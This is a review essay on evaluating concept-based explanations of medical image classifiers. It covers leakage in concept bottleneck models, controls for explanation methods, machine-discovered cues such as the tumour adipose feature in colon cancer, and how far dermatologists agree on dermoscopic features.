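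Some methods describe a model in expert vocabulary whatever the model does. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues also tried CME, which maps a network's activity onto named features and then builds a decision tree from them. They used 25 features from the Derm7pt labels, so every branch of the tree had a dermatological name because no other names were available. The tree reproduced the network's output fairly well, with an AUC of 0.88. But if the network relied on ink, the tree could represent this only through any of the 25 features that happened to occur with ink. The researchers warn that this forced mapping can hide shortcuts and make it easier to believe wrongly that the network is behaving well.

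A concept vector can also respond to something that appears alongside the feature it is named after. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), false positives for the "building" vector suggested that it relied on sky, and false positives for the "car" vector contained roads and buildings.

A model may not use a concept even when the concept is correctly named and can be decoded from the model's activity. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tested a skin classifier that had never seen a certain artificial microscope-lens mark in training, and so could not have learned to rely on it. The researchers added the mark to the test images, more and more often on melanomas. As the mark's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, its importance as measured by a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads one concept from the network's activity) reached up to 12% of the total.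 With the paper's own method, which divides the variation in a layer among all the concepts and the diagnosis together, the mark's importance stayed below 1% in the last two layers. Specialists chose expert features because they go with the diagnosis, so a probe is likely to exaggerate their importance too.

### Controls that separate the causes

Comparison with **random concepts** shows how much of a score comes from lenient matching or a generic list. In Lazard and colleagues' study, random terms had an F1 of 0.09. For each autoencoder item, Wesp and colleagues measured how similar the organs were in the ten images that activated it most, and called the item coherent if it beat the average for random sets of ten. Many random sets would also beat that average, so a stricter test would compare each item with the top few per cent of random sets. Researchers compare concept activation vectors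 with vectors fitted to random images, but the result can still depend heavily on which images serve as examples without the concept. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes that choice as rather arbitrary.

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations depend on what a model has learned by comparing heatmaps from trained networks with heatmaps from networks that had random weights or had been trained on random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. The others produced much the same heatmaps either way, including sensible-looking ones of handwritten digits for a network that could not tell digits apart.

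*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that an untrained network's architecture already suits images, so the network may still score above zero. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a good explanation may legitimately change little when researchers randomise only the upper layers, because the lower ones still carry some of the same information. It is therefore sensible to compare how much better a trained network scores than a random one. Wesp and colleagues scored how consistently autoencoder items tracked particular organs. Depending on the settings, the scores ran from 0.038 to 0.202 for the random network and from 0.036 to 0.394 for a trained medical one. The trained network scored clearly higher at its best settings, but no better than random at its worst.

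A network trained on shuffled labels has learned something, but not the diagnosis. Rahman and colleagues first trained one such network, and its largest response to any feature was 0.023 times the typical largest response of the real melanoma classifiers. However, the network's output barely varied for any image, and correcting for this raised the ratio to 0.47. They then trained 17 more and found that shuffled networks could also produce statistically significant responses and rank one feature above the others. The size of the standardised effect still separated them from networks trained on a real feature. A single shuffled network can therefore be misleading, and a *p*-value is not enough to distinguish shuffled networks from those trained on a real feature.

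These controls don't measure how often a method misses a feature that the model uses. Measuring that requires a **positive control**, a network trained to detect one known feature. Rahman and colleagues built 16 by pairing images that differed in one checklist feature but were closely matched on the other six. Concept activation vectors identified the right feature in 11 of the 16 networks, and the five misses included all four networks based on a vision transformer. A melanoma classifier may therefore well be using pigmentation even when such a vector suggests that it isn't. The audit with altered images identified the right feature in all 16 networks, and in all 12 when the test was repeated with labels from a second network. The repeat covered only three of the four features, because the fourth had too few image pairs. Real classifiers are harder to test because they may combine several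 features that occur together.

Direct intervention comes closest to measuring whether a model uses a feature. The researcher changes the feature, keeps everything else the same and observes the output. The change can be made in the image or inside the network, as when Zafeiriou and colleagues set named items to zero. Keeping everything else the same is difficult. When Rahman and colleagues increased pigmentation in their generated images, a separate network's reading for pigmentation rose by 3.2 standard deviations, and its reading for the veil rose by 7.2. A classifier that responds to this change uses something that changed, but not necessarily pigmentation.

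The critics' own standard, faithfulness, is also unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can measure it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

The objection can also apply to concept bottleneck models, even though their diagnosis has to pass through the named features. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such built-in interpretability is only a claim until somebody tests it. It fails mainly through leakage.

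Suppose a model for mammograms has a unit labelled "spiculated margin" that outputs a probability. Two masses without spicules might get 0.02 and 0.15, and a researcher who checks the unit would count both as correct. But the second number may be higher because that mass is larger or comes from a different scanner. The part of the model that predicts cancer receives these probabilities rather than a yes or no, so it can learn that masses scoring 0.15 are cancerous more often than masses scoring 0.02. The explanation then attributes the decision to the margin when it really depended on size or scanner, even though the unit's label is correct.

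How much extra information about the class leaks into the feature scores depends partly on how the predictors are trained. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes training the class predictor on the true feature labels, on the scores of a finished feature predictor, or together with the feature predictor. Joint training directly rewards feature scores that carry this extra information. Researchers had hoped that finishing the feature predictor first would prevent the leakage.

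Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a network's output for a concept can carry information unrelated to that concept. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer was "no" for every image, so the concepts could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. A second network then learned to do this from the two concept probabilities alone. It should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%. The probability of being a 4 followed the main direction in which the images varied (a correlation of −0.72), and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

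The problem is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the class depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, but the model had named units for only two. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third fact, which nobody could have known from the units' names.

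The newest measurements come from Saralajew and colleagues, who used the CUB bird photographs. They first trained classifiers on the annotators' own marks for 112 features in each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Papers on bottleneck models commonly report more than 70%. Part of the gap may be due to the annotations rather than a flaw in the bottleneck models. A single paid worker annotated each photograph, and these workers made mistakes. A network may also detect degrees of a feature that a yes-or-no mark doesn't record.

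To trace the rest, they restricted how much of the photograph each feature score could draw on. When the scores could draw on the whole image, a simple classifier using only those scores identified 72% of the birds. When each score came from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, this fell to 43%, close to the accuracy the annotators' marks support. Joint training on the species raised it to 55%, but the accuracy of the features themselves dropped from 90% to 71%. The small patches required a different network, which may have affected the results in other ways, so the figures are not an exact breakdown.

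The usual check on the features would have missed this. The standard bottleneck model agreed with the species-level labels 94.8% of the time, whereas a model that predicted only the features the annotators saw in each photograph would have agreed about 82% of the time. The extra agreement is a warning sign because the model can get it only by recognising the species and filling in the features that usually go with it. Tests that locate or hide the relevant body part also suggest that the model does this.

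A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the concept's true value does. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052, and a model called ECBM scored a nearly perfect 0.002. However, ECBM predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts explain its predictions even less than the ordinary model's do.

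Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is worth having, because real feature lists are almost always incomplete and a model confined to one will be inaccurate. He gave a CUB model 22 named features and 500 unnamed units, and trained it to predict the species correctly when given the true feature values. It identified 73% of the birds, compared with 48% for a strict model with only the named features, and predicted those features about as accurately. It also used them in much the same way. For a typical species, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted units were also in the strict model's top five, while two runs of the strict model shared 4.5. When the larger model was not trained to predict species from the true feature values, the overlap was only 2.0.

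This is good evidence that extra information does not have to corrupt the named features. But those features do not account for a gain of about 25 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but argues that they are still useful, as experts' own partial explanations often are. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be harmless, but want researchers to find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

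### What agreement can still show

Many researchers still consider plausibility essential. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people cannot make sense of an explanation without it, and *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it necessary for every purpose. Their position is strongest when researchers have tested faithfulness separately. Suppose interventions have shown that a melanoma classifier relies on three concepts, and a dermatologist recognises two of them as the blue-white veil and the atypical pigment network. She can look for both in the next lesion and overrule the model when it reports a veil that is not there, which she could not do if she recognised none of the concepts.

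Weina Jin and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They would keep plausibility as a means to an end and judge it by whether it helps people spot the model's errors. It can do this only if explanations are more plausible when the model is right than when it is wrong. In their earlier work on brain tumours, the correlation between plausibility and correctness was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Even explanations that pass this test may not be faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it but learn nothing about how the model works. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that more plausible explanations from language models tended to be more faithful, but the sample was small and another language model judged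 the plausibility.

Users can also understand a concept that doesn't match an expert diagnostic feature. Weina Jin and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises bees by the flowers they sit on. A heatmap over the petals is puzzling, but adding the word "flower" lets anyone see what the model is doing and why it will fail. A dermatologist can likewise understand "surgical ink" without a checklist, and it may be the most useful concept an explanation could give her, but scoring against the checklist would count it as an error. If the aim is for users to check the model, a better measure is how many concepts a specialist can recognise, whether or not they are diagnostic signs. Wu and colleagues came close to this when they counted the units that specialists could name.

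The objection therefore holds in full against an agreement score alone, which cannot show what the model uses. It is weaker for labels that experts define by the listed features, such as squamous lung cancer. Once the controls are in place, the remaining problem is which method to choose. If two methods are equally faithful, a hospital has good reason to prefer the one that agrees better with its doctors. A researcher looking for signs that doctors have missed has reason to be wary of that method, because a method can also agree well by translating everything into terms doctors already know.

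## The case for valid cues that experts do not list

In the invented melanoma example, six of the 12 concepts were unlisted and F1 was about 0.55. Suppose one of those six responds to a real sign of melanoma that nobody has described. If the researcher deletes that concept, precision rises from 6/12 to 6/11, recall stays at 0.60, and F1 rises to 0.57. Deleting the concept for surgical ink would raise F1 by the same amount. A researcher who uses F1 to tune a method or choose between two will therefore tend to end up with the version that finds no new signs.

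There are good reasons to think that experts' lists omit some valid cues. *Computational pathology definitions, best practices, and recommendations for regulatory guidance* (Abels et al., 2019) points out that pathologists may not have discovered a feature yet, or may be unable to see it. They may also see a feature without using it. For example, deep learning can detect changes in the supporting tissue (stroma) around an early breast lesion that correlate with the lesion's grade. Pathologists know that tumours change the tissue around them, but they may not use those changes in diagnosis.

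The way specialists test their lists also leaves gaps. The odds ratios behind the seven-point checklist cover only signs that had been proposed by 1998, so they could leave out a strong predictor of melanoma.

A sceptic can accept that valid cues probably exist outside the experts' list and still doubt that any particular cluster of patches is one of them. Answering this doubt requires cases in which a concept that a model found outside the list turned out to be worth learning.

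### Tumour cells beside fat

In stage II colorectal cancer, the tumour has not reached the lymph nodes. Only a small subset of patients benefit from chemotherapy after surgery, and doctors have trouble identifying them. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a model to predict death from the cancer in stage II and III patients, using 27,300 slides from 3,652 cases at the Medical University of Graz. One network marked the tumour on each slide. A second learned to predict survival from patches of the marked regions, with no instruction about which features matter. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 in 1,239 patients it had not seen, and 0.69 in another 738 from later years.

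Routine clinical and pathological features, such as age, tumour grade, depth of invasion and spread to the lymph nodes, accounted for only 18% of the variance in the model's risk scores. That figure probably exaggerates how far the model departed from expert knowledge, because Wulczyn and colleagues had no patient-level data on several features that pathologists already know to be prognostic, including microsatellite instability and tumour budding (single cells or tiny groups breaking away from the tumour). Such features may account for some of the other 82%.

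To describe what else drove the scores, the researchers used another network, trained on ordinary photographs to judge whether two images look alike. They ran 100,000 tumour patches through it and sorted the resulting vectors into 200 clusters. For each patient, they calculated the percentage of tumour patches in each cluster, then fitted a regression that predicted the model's risk score from those percentages. The 200 clusters accounted for 73% of the variance in risk scores in one group of patients and 80% in the other. The ten most useful clusters accounted for 57% and 61%.

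Pathologists already knew most of those ten patterns and described them in ordinary terms after looking at sample patches. High-risk clusters tended to show small groups of high-grade cells, and low-risk clusters showed lower-grade tumour that still formed glands. So part of the jump from 18% to 80% came from measuring familiar properties in much finer detail than a grade of one, two or three allows. One of the ten clusters consisted of out-of-focus patches. It was associated with low risk in the first group of patients, but the association was not statistically significant in the second.

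The model gave patches in cluster 72 an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster. Cancer cells in blood or lymph vessels scored highest among the known features that pathologists had outlined on the slides, at 1.03. The patches in cluster 72 showed small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells next to a substantial amount of fat. Wulczyn and colleagues called this the **tumour adipose feature**, or TAF. On its own, the percentage of TAF in a patient's tumour predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.66 in the first group and 0.68 in the second, close to the full model's performance.

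TAF still predicted survival when the researchers repeated the analysis on tumours in the same depth category, T3. They ran this check because TAF might only reflect depth of invasion, which pathologists already record. Much of the fat near the colon lies on its outer side, so a tumour that touches fat may simply have grown through the wall.

They did not establish that the model uses the feature in the strict sense. The clusters came from a different network, and nobody tested the model on patches with the fat changed and the tumour cells left alone. Small groups of poorly differentiated cells are a bad sign in themselves, and the model may have responded mainly to those. This hardly matters to a pathologist, because the cue is valid if tumour cells beside fat predict death in new patients, whatever the network was responding to.

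### Whether pathologists could learn it

Wulczyn and colleagues next tested whether people could see the pattern. Two pathologists and three other researchers studied 50 patches from the cluster, practised on 50 more with feedback, and then judged 200 new patches, half of them from the cluster. The pathologists agreed with the clustering algorithm on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the others on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. All five co-wrote the paper, so the results are better evidence that people can see the pattern than that an outsider would learn it quickly.

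L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*. Two pathologists at a hospital in Monza, Italy, studied the example patches and then, without knowing the patients' outcomes, examined every tumour slide from 258 consecutive colon cancer cases under a microscope. Each recorded TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread. They chose the same category for 72% of cases. On the simpler question of whether TAF was widespread, they agreed for 90% of cases (a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

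The researchers had decided in advance to count TAF as present if it occurred in several places or was widespread. After adjustment for stage, patients with TAF died at 1.55 times the rate of those without it (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). For deaths from the cancer itself, the ratio was 1.86, but this was not statistically significant (0.95 to 3.62). Only 36 of the 123 deaths were from the cancer, which left little data for that comparison.

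With the cases split into all four categories, patients with widespread TAF had 1.87 times the death rate of patients with none and 2.29 times the rate of death from the cancer. Patients with TAF in one place had 0.91 times the overall death rate of patients with none, and those with TAF in several places had 1.00 times that rate, though both intervals were wide. So the evidence supports widespread TAF as a warning sign and gives no reason to worry about a single spot. After further adjustment for age, sex, grade and other features, widespread TAF still predicted both outcomes, though the interval for cancer deaths barely excluded 1 (ratio 2.19, interval 1.01 to 4.75).

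Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) presents this work as the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, of medical experts learning a new feature from machine learning. The evidence is unusually complete because a model trained on outcomes led to a pattern, people learned to recognise it, and their judgements, made without a computer, predicted survival in another country.

### A similar feature that pathologists found by eye

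In September 2021, five months after the TAF paper, *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* (Martin, Grosser and colleagues, 2021) proposed a marker for colon cancer found with a microscope. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, somewhere along its advancing edge, at least one tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, a review by the marker's originators, describes the discoveries of TAF and SARIFA as simultaneous.

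Members of both teams later compared the two features in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024). Of 175 published TAF patches, 117 (67%) also met the definition of SARIFA. All 25 patches closest to the centre of the cluster met it, and none of 125 patches from outside the cluster did. In most of the mismatches, a strip of scar-like tissue or inflammation separated the tumour from the fat. In some, only mucus touched the fat, and in a few, the tissue next to the fat was inflammatory cells or nerve tissue that resembled tumour.

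The machine's feature is therefore broader, and the extra patches it includes may add little. Reitsam and colleagues found TAF in 45 of 138 SARIFA-negative colorectal cancers from TCGA, and those 45 patients did not have significantly worse survival than the other 93. The numbers are small and overall survival did lean in the expected direction (*p* = 0.22), so near-contact may still carry some risk, but the result fits the idea that direct contact matters most. The clustering algorithm sorted patches by general appearance, so it could not separate direct contact from near-contact. Pathologists made that distinction, and their feature is easier to apply because nobody has to decide how close counts as near.

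The newest evidence, from July 2026, also concerns the pathologists' version. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 cohorts with 6,475 cases, of which between 16% and 49% were positive. In the seven cohorts with suitable data, positive patients died of the cancer at 1.77 times the rate of negative ones (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01), after each study's own adjustments. The ratio for deaths from any cause was 1.53, based on five cohorts. In two Finnish cohorts, contact with fat remained an independent predictor after full adjustment, whereas tumour budding, which pathologists already report routinely, did not. All the studies were retrospective, and there were too few to check whether negative results had gone unpublished. Two of the review's four authors also work at Augsburg, where pathologists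 first described the marker. Even so, the estimates agree closely across hospitals and countries.

### How new the machine's feature was

The components of TAF were already familiar to pathologists. They had long recorded how deep a tumour goes, which shows whether it has reached the outer fat, and they distinguished tumours with a ragged, infiltrating edge from those with a smooth, pushing one. Wulczyn and colleagues noted that TAF resembles the ragged kind. The new part was treating tumour cells next to fat as a sign in its own right, one that adds information about survival beyond depth and grade.

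A group of pathologists made nearly the same discovery without a machine. This weakens the claim that models can detect what people cannot, but it is also the best available evidence that the model's departure from the list was a real discovery, because two groups using very different methods converged on it. Later models provide further support. The review by SARIFA's originators describes a network, trained by another team to predict prognosis from immune cells, whose heatmaps unexpectedly highlighted fat cells close to the tumour. Another model, which predicted spread to the lymph nodes, relied on a similar pattern. But Reitsam and colleagues also mention a prognostic model that depended more on connective tissue, so the convergence is not universal.

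The most awkward problem with scoring against expert lists is that the result depends on when the list was compiled. Cluster 72 is an error against a list compiled in January 2021, but a tolerant judge would count it as a match against a list compiled today that includes contact between tumour and fat, even though neither the model nor the tissue has changed. Defenders of expert lists could reply that any reference work behaves this way, and that a key should be as good as current knowledge allows. That is fair, but it means a low precision score holds only until the list is updated.

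### Sun damage around a keratosis

Specialists can also understand a cue well and still not use it in practice. In earlier work, for example, dermatologists had misclassified pigmented actinic keratoses, which result from long exposure to ultraviolet light, often enough to account for part of an AI system's advantage over human experts. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, looked for an explanation in the heatmaps of a network that sorts pigmented lesions into seven diagnoses.

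For each image, they divided the average heatmap value in the skin around the lesion by the average inside it. The ratio was 0.48 when the network predicted actinic keratosis and 0.32 for the other diagnoses. The heatmaps were still strongest on the lesion, but the surrounding skin contributed relatively more for keratoses. The researchers interpreted this as a response to sun damage, which is always present in the skin around an actinic keratosis and often absent around other lesions. They suspected that people concentrate on the lesion and miss this clue.

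To test the idea, they gave fourth-year medical students a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy and had them diagnose 25 images, six of which showed actinic keratoses. The lecturer then told the students to look for sun-damaged skin around the lesion, and the students repeated the test on the same images. Among the 189 students who answered enough questions, correct diagnoses of actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

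The study had no control group, and repeating a test can improve scores by itself. The students might also have started calling more lesions keratoses, which would raise their accuracy on keratoses without any gain in skill. The overall results make both explanations less likely. Accuracy across all 25 images rose from 55.2% to 59.1%. Keratoses made up 24% of the images, so a gain of 14.8 points on them would add about 3.6 points to the total, nearly the whole increase. Accuracy on the other 19 images therefore hardly changed overall. Practice alone should have raised it, and labelling lesions as keratoses indiscriminately should have lowered it, although the two effects could have cancelled out.

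The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners can use this clue immediately, but it provides no evidence that they would remember it a month later or apply it to a different set of keratoses. It also did not test trained dermatologists.

A heatmap shows where in the image the relevant information lies, but not what that information is. The skin around the lesion contains sun damage, but it may also contain hairs, unusual lighting or the blurred edge of the lesion itself. Even if the network did respond to sun damage, it may have done so partly because sun damage indicated which clinic the image came from. Some of the test images came from a practice in Queensland whose patients typically have chronically sun-damaged skin. If keratoses in the training data came mainly from similar places, the background would predict the label through the image's source as well as through the real link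 between sun damage and keratoses. Tschandl and colleagues did not alter the background to see whether the diagnosis changed.

The students' gain would be just as real if the network had been responding to hairs. Dermatologists already knew what causes actinic keratoses, and they used that knowledge to interpret the heatmaps. The network drew their attention back to a part of the picture they had been neglecting. That was useful, but more modest than discovering a diagnostic sign, and an expert could have suggested looking there without a network.

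### What machine features add to the Gleason score

If a model has found something outside the expert list, adding its features to the experts' criteria should improve predictions. Yamamoto, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2019) ran this test on prostate cancer in *Automated acquisition of explainable knowledge from unannotated histopathology images*. They processed slides from 100 patients with two ordinary autoencoders, which compress images and rebuild them, one at low magnification and one at high. A clustering step then reduced the tissue to 100 recurring patterns. The researchers counted these patterns in other patients' slides and used the counts to predict whether the cancer would return after surgery, as measured by a blood test. For comparison, expert pathologists gave every case a Gleason score.

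| Patients and period | Gleason score | Machine features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital, one year | 0.744 | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Original hospital, five years | 0.695 | 0.721 | 0.758 |
| Two other hospitals, one year | 0.721 | 0.845 | 0.884 |

The figures are AUCs. Combining the machine features with the Gleason score did best every time, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the machine features, because Yamamoto and colleagues tried three statistical models and the one-year figures are for the best of them. The two other hospitals contributed only 95 patients, so the uncertainty there is large, with a confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.89 for the Gleason score.

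Improving on one expert list does not establish a discovery, because a concept missing from that list can still be standard knowledge elsewhere in the same specialty. A specialist in prostate pathology looked at the most typical images of each pattern and found that many of the patterns were the Gleason patterns themselves, which the autoencoders had learned without any cancer labels. Another pattern showed cauterised tissue at the surgical margin with no cancer in it. Pathologists already know that a clean margin is a good sign, but it is not part of the Gleason score. The researchers mention margin status as a possible reason why the combination did better.

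The most interesting candidate was the stroma in areas without cancer. It tended to be dense in the images typical of patients whose cancer came back and loose in those typical of patients who stayed well. Pathologists do not usually evaluate this tissue in prostate samples. But the description comes from a single pathologist, who was also an author, and the external test evaluated the machine features together, not the stroma alone. For the stroma to be as well established as TAF, pathologists would have to grade it by eye in new patients and show that their grades predict recurrence.

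### A gap in the list that nobody can name

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report considerably more knee pain than other patients, and their grades account for little of the difference. The extra pain may have causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the scale may miss something inside the knee.

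To test the second possibility, researchers trained a network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, without using the radiologists' grades, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade cut this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score cut it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The network's score also accounted for more of the gap between poorer and richer patients (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and between patients without and with a college degree (30%, compared with 8%).

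The network's score also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, which suggests that the network did not reduce the racial gap merely by recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain accordingly. Networks trained without any Black patients reduced the gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but mixed samples reduced it 4.9 times as much on average. So an expert list may tend to omit the features that matter most for people the experts did not study.

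The grade and the other features that radiologists commonly measure accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's score. The rest probably includes a visible sign of painful disease that radiologists do not record, but the researchers could not identify it. The network is useful for explaining differences between groups, but it predicted pain poorly in absolute terms. It accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

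Wulczyn and colleagues had identified a pattern, TAF, and had to show that it mattered. The knee researchers had the opposite problem because they could show that something mattered but could not identify it. A concept discovery method applied to the knee network might find the missing sign, but a benchmark built from the radiologists' features would count it as an error.

The knee, prostate and colorectal studies all trained or selected their features using pain, recurrence or death as the label. Expert lists are most likely to be incomplete for labels of this kind. Training a network to reproduce the Kellgren–Lawrence grade would have done little to make it represent a sign that the grade ignores.

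### How many proposed features have held up

Nobody can calculate what share of the visual features suggested by models proved valid, because researchers keep no common record of them. Wulczyn and colleagues produced 200 clusters, had pathologists describe ten, and took one forward. Yamamoto and colleagues produced 100 patterns, and pathologists have graded none of them individually in new patients. Lazard and colleagues' 34 hypotheses are also untested.

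One in 200 is the share of clusters that were followed up, not the share that would have succeeded. Wulczyn and colleagues report that other clusters also seemed to predict survival independently, so several more might have passed. But failures are less likely to be published, so a team that taught pathologists a feature and found no link with survival might never have reported it. The true success rate could be much higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

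In 2023, L'Imperio and colleagues described TAF as the first feature in pathology to pass every stage from a model's output to pathologists' own scores in independent patients. A year later, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue marker first found by deep learning that had entered routine practice. The strongest confirmation since then comes from the 2026 review of 12 cohorts, but it supports the neighbouring feature that people found by eye.

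The number of candidate cues has grown enormously. In June 2026, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on more than 120 million tissue patches from 32 types of cancer and obtained about 10,000 concepts that were active often enough to study. They single out hobnailing, in which cells bulge from the surface, as a "previously unrecognized biomarker" of *EGFR* mutations in lung cancer. The link to the mutation needs testing in new patients, and the claim that it was unrecognized needs checking against the older pathology literature. The prostate study's surgical margins show how easily a known sign can look new to a team working from one list.

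Features associated with mutations call for particular caution. The Pathologist (2026) reports research showing that models that predict molecular markers from tissue images often rely on other, related markers or on the tumour's general characteristics. The models performed considerably worse when the researchers compared only tumours of the same grade or with the same related markers, and a simple model based on the pathologist's grade sometimes did as well as a complex network. A concept from such a model may be visible and correctly described but still be a sign of high grade that happens to accompany the mutation.

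An unlisted concept picked at random deserves little credence when there are thousands of concepts and so few confirmations. But TAF was not a random pick, because it had by far the highest risk score of 200 clusters and had passed a check against the most obvious known explanation before any pathologist in Monza looked at a slide. Testing it there took two specialists and all the available tumour slides from 258 cases, which is feasible for a handful of candidates but not for 10,000.

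This way of choosing candidates favours features that people can describe. Researchers chose TAF because pathologists could look at 15 patches and agree that they showed tumour beside fat. A cluster that predicted survival equally well but showed nothing pathologists could recognise would have been much harder to teach, and the unexplained part of the knee network's score may come from features like this. Cues that resemble the features already on an expert list are the most likely to be added, so even a list that researchers regularly update with machine discoveries will tend to omit what people find hard to see.

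## How far experts agree on their features, and whether they diagnose by them

To test whether a machine concept matches the blue-white veil, a researcher needs images labelled as having a veil or not. But two dermatologists who know the same definition can disagree about whether a lesion has one. Even a concept that detects veils perfectly will then be wrong according to one of them.

Carrera and colleagues measured how well dermoscope users agree on which features a lesion shows. They recruited 130 participants through the website of the International Dermoscopy Society, about three quarters of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. Each participant recorded which of several dozen features were present in images from one of 12 sets, drawn from 477 lesions (119 melanomas and 358 moles). A typical lesion had 12 raters. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation,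 which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Agreement was 0.43 for architectural disorder, 0.34 for the veil, 0.21 for an atypical network and 0.11 for regression (signs that part of the lesion is fading). It was highest, at 0.46, for the absence of visible blood vessels.

Disagreement also weakens the evidence that a feature predicts melanoma. If some raters see a veil where there is none and others miss a real one, their answers will predict melanoma less well than the veil itself does. The veil's odds ratio in this study was 2.3, compared with 11.1 when the checklist's developers tested it in 1998. This study's lesions were also harder to diagnose, with few ordinary moles among them, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to disagreement.

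### Agreement in other dermoscopy studies

The participants had varied experience and the tutorials were optional, so a panel of specialists might be expected to agree much more closely. *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues, 2003) reports a consensus meeting held over the internet, in which 40 experienced dermoscopists rated 108 lesions. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists in Madrid rated 200 images. Both teams used kappa, which for yes-or-no ratings gives values similar to the intraclass correlation.

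| Feature | 40 experts, 2003 | 130 participants, 2016 | Five observers, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white veil | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Atypical network | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Regression | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Streaks | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Irregular blotches | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Atypical vessels | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Asymmetry of pattern or structure | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Agreement on the veil is almost identical in all three studies, while agreement on regression varies fourfold. Part of the difference probably comes from the raters, and part may come from the images. When few lesions show a feature, the coefficient tends to fall because there is little real variation for raters to agree about. Carrera and colleagues' participants reported regression in only 12% of their ratings, while the experts in the 2003 study reported it in 64% of their ratings of melanomas and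 24% of their ratings of other lesions.

Agreement in Madrid ranged from 0.05 for structureless brown areas to 0.55 for shiny white streaks. Carrera and colleagues had found an agreement of only 0.16 for shiny white structures, so experts can agree poorly on a feature in one study and fairly well in another.

The experts in the 2003 study also rated 20 of the lesions a second time. Their agreement with their own earlier answers was typically 0.52 for the veil and 0.66 for regression, higher than their agreement with one another. So carelessness explains only part of the disagreement, and experts also seem to differ consistently in what they call a veil.

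### Textbook examples

In *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues tested agreement under conditions close to a best case. They asked leading dermoscopists for images in which a given feature was unmistakable, chose 248 covering 31 features, and had five experts rate each image. For the blue-white veil, their preferred coefficient, Gwet's AC, was 0.76, which they class as excellent. Fleiss' kappa for the same ratings was −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

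Both coefficients have the form (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), but they estimate chance differently. Pairs of experts agreed about the veil 80% of the time. The published figures both follow if the experts answered "present" in 90% of their ratings:

- Fleiss' kappa takes chance agreement to be 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which gives (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18 = −0.11.
- Gwet's AC takes it to be 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which gives (0.80 − 0.18)/0.82 = 0.76.

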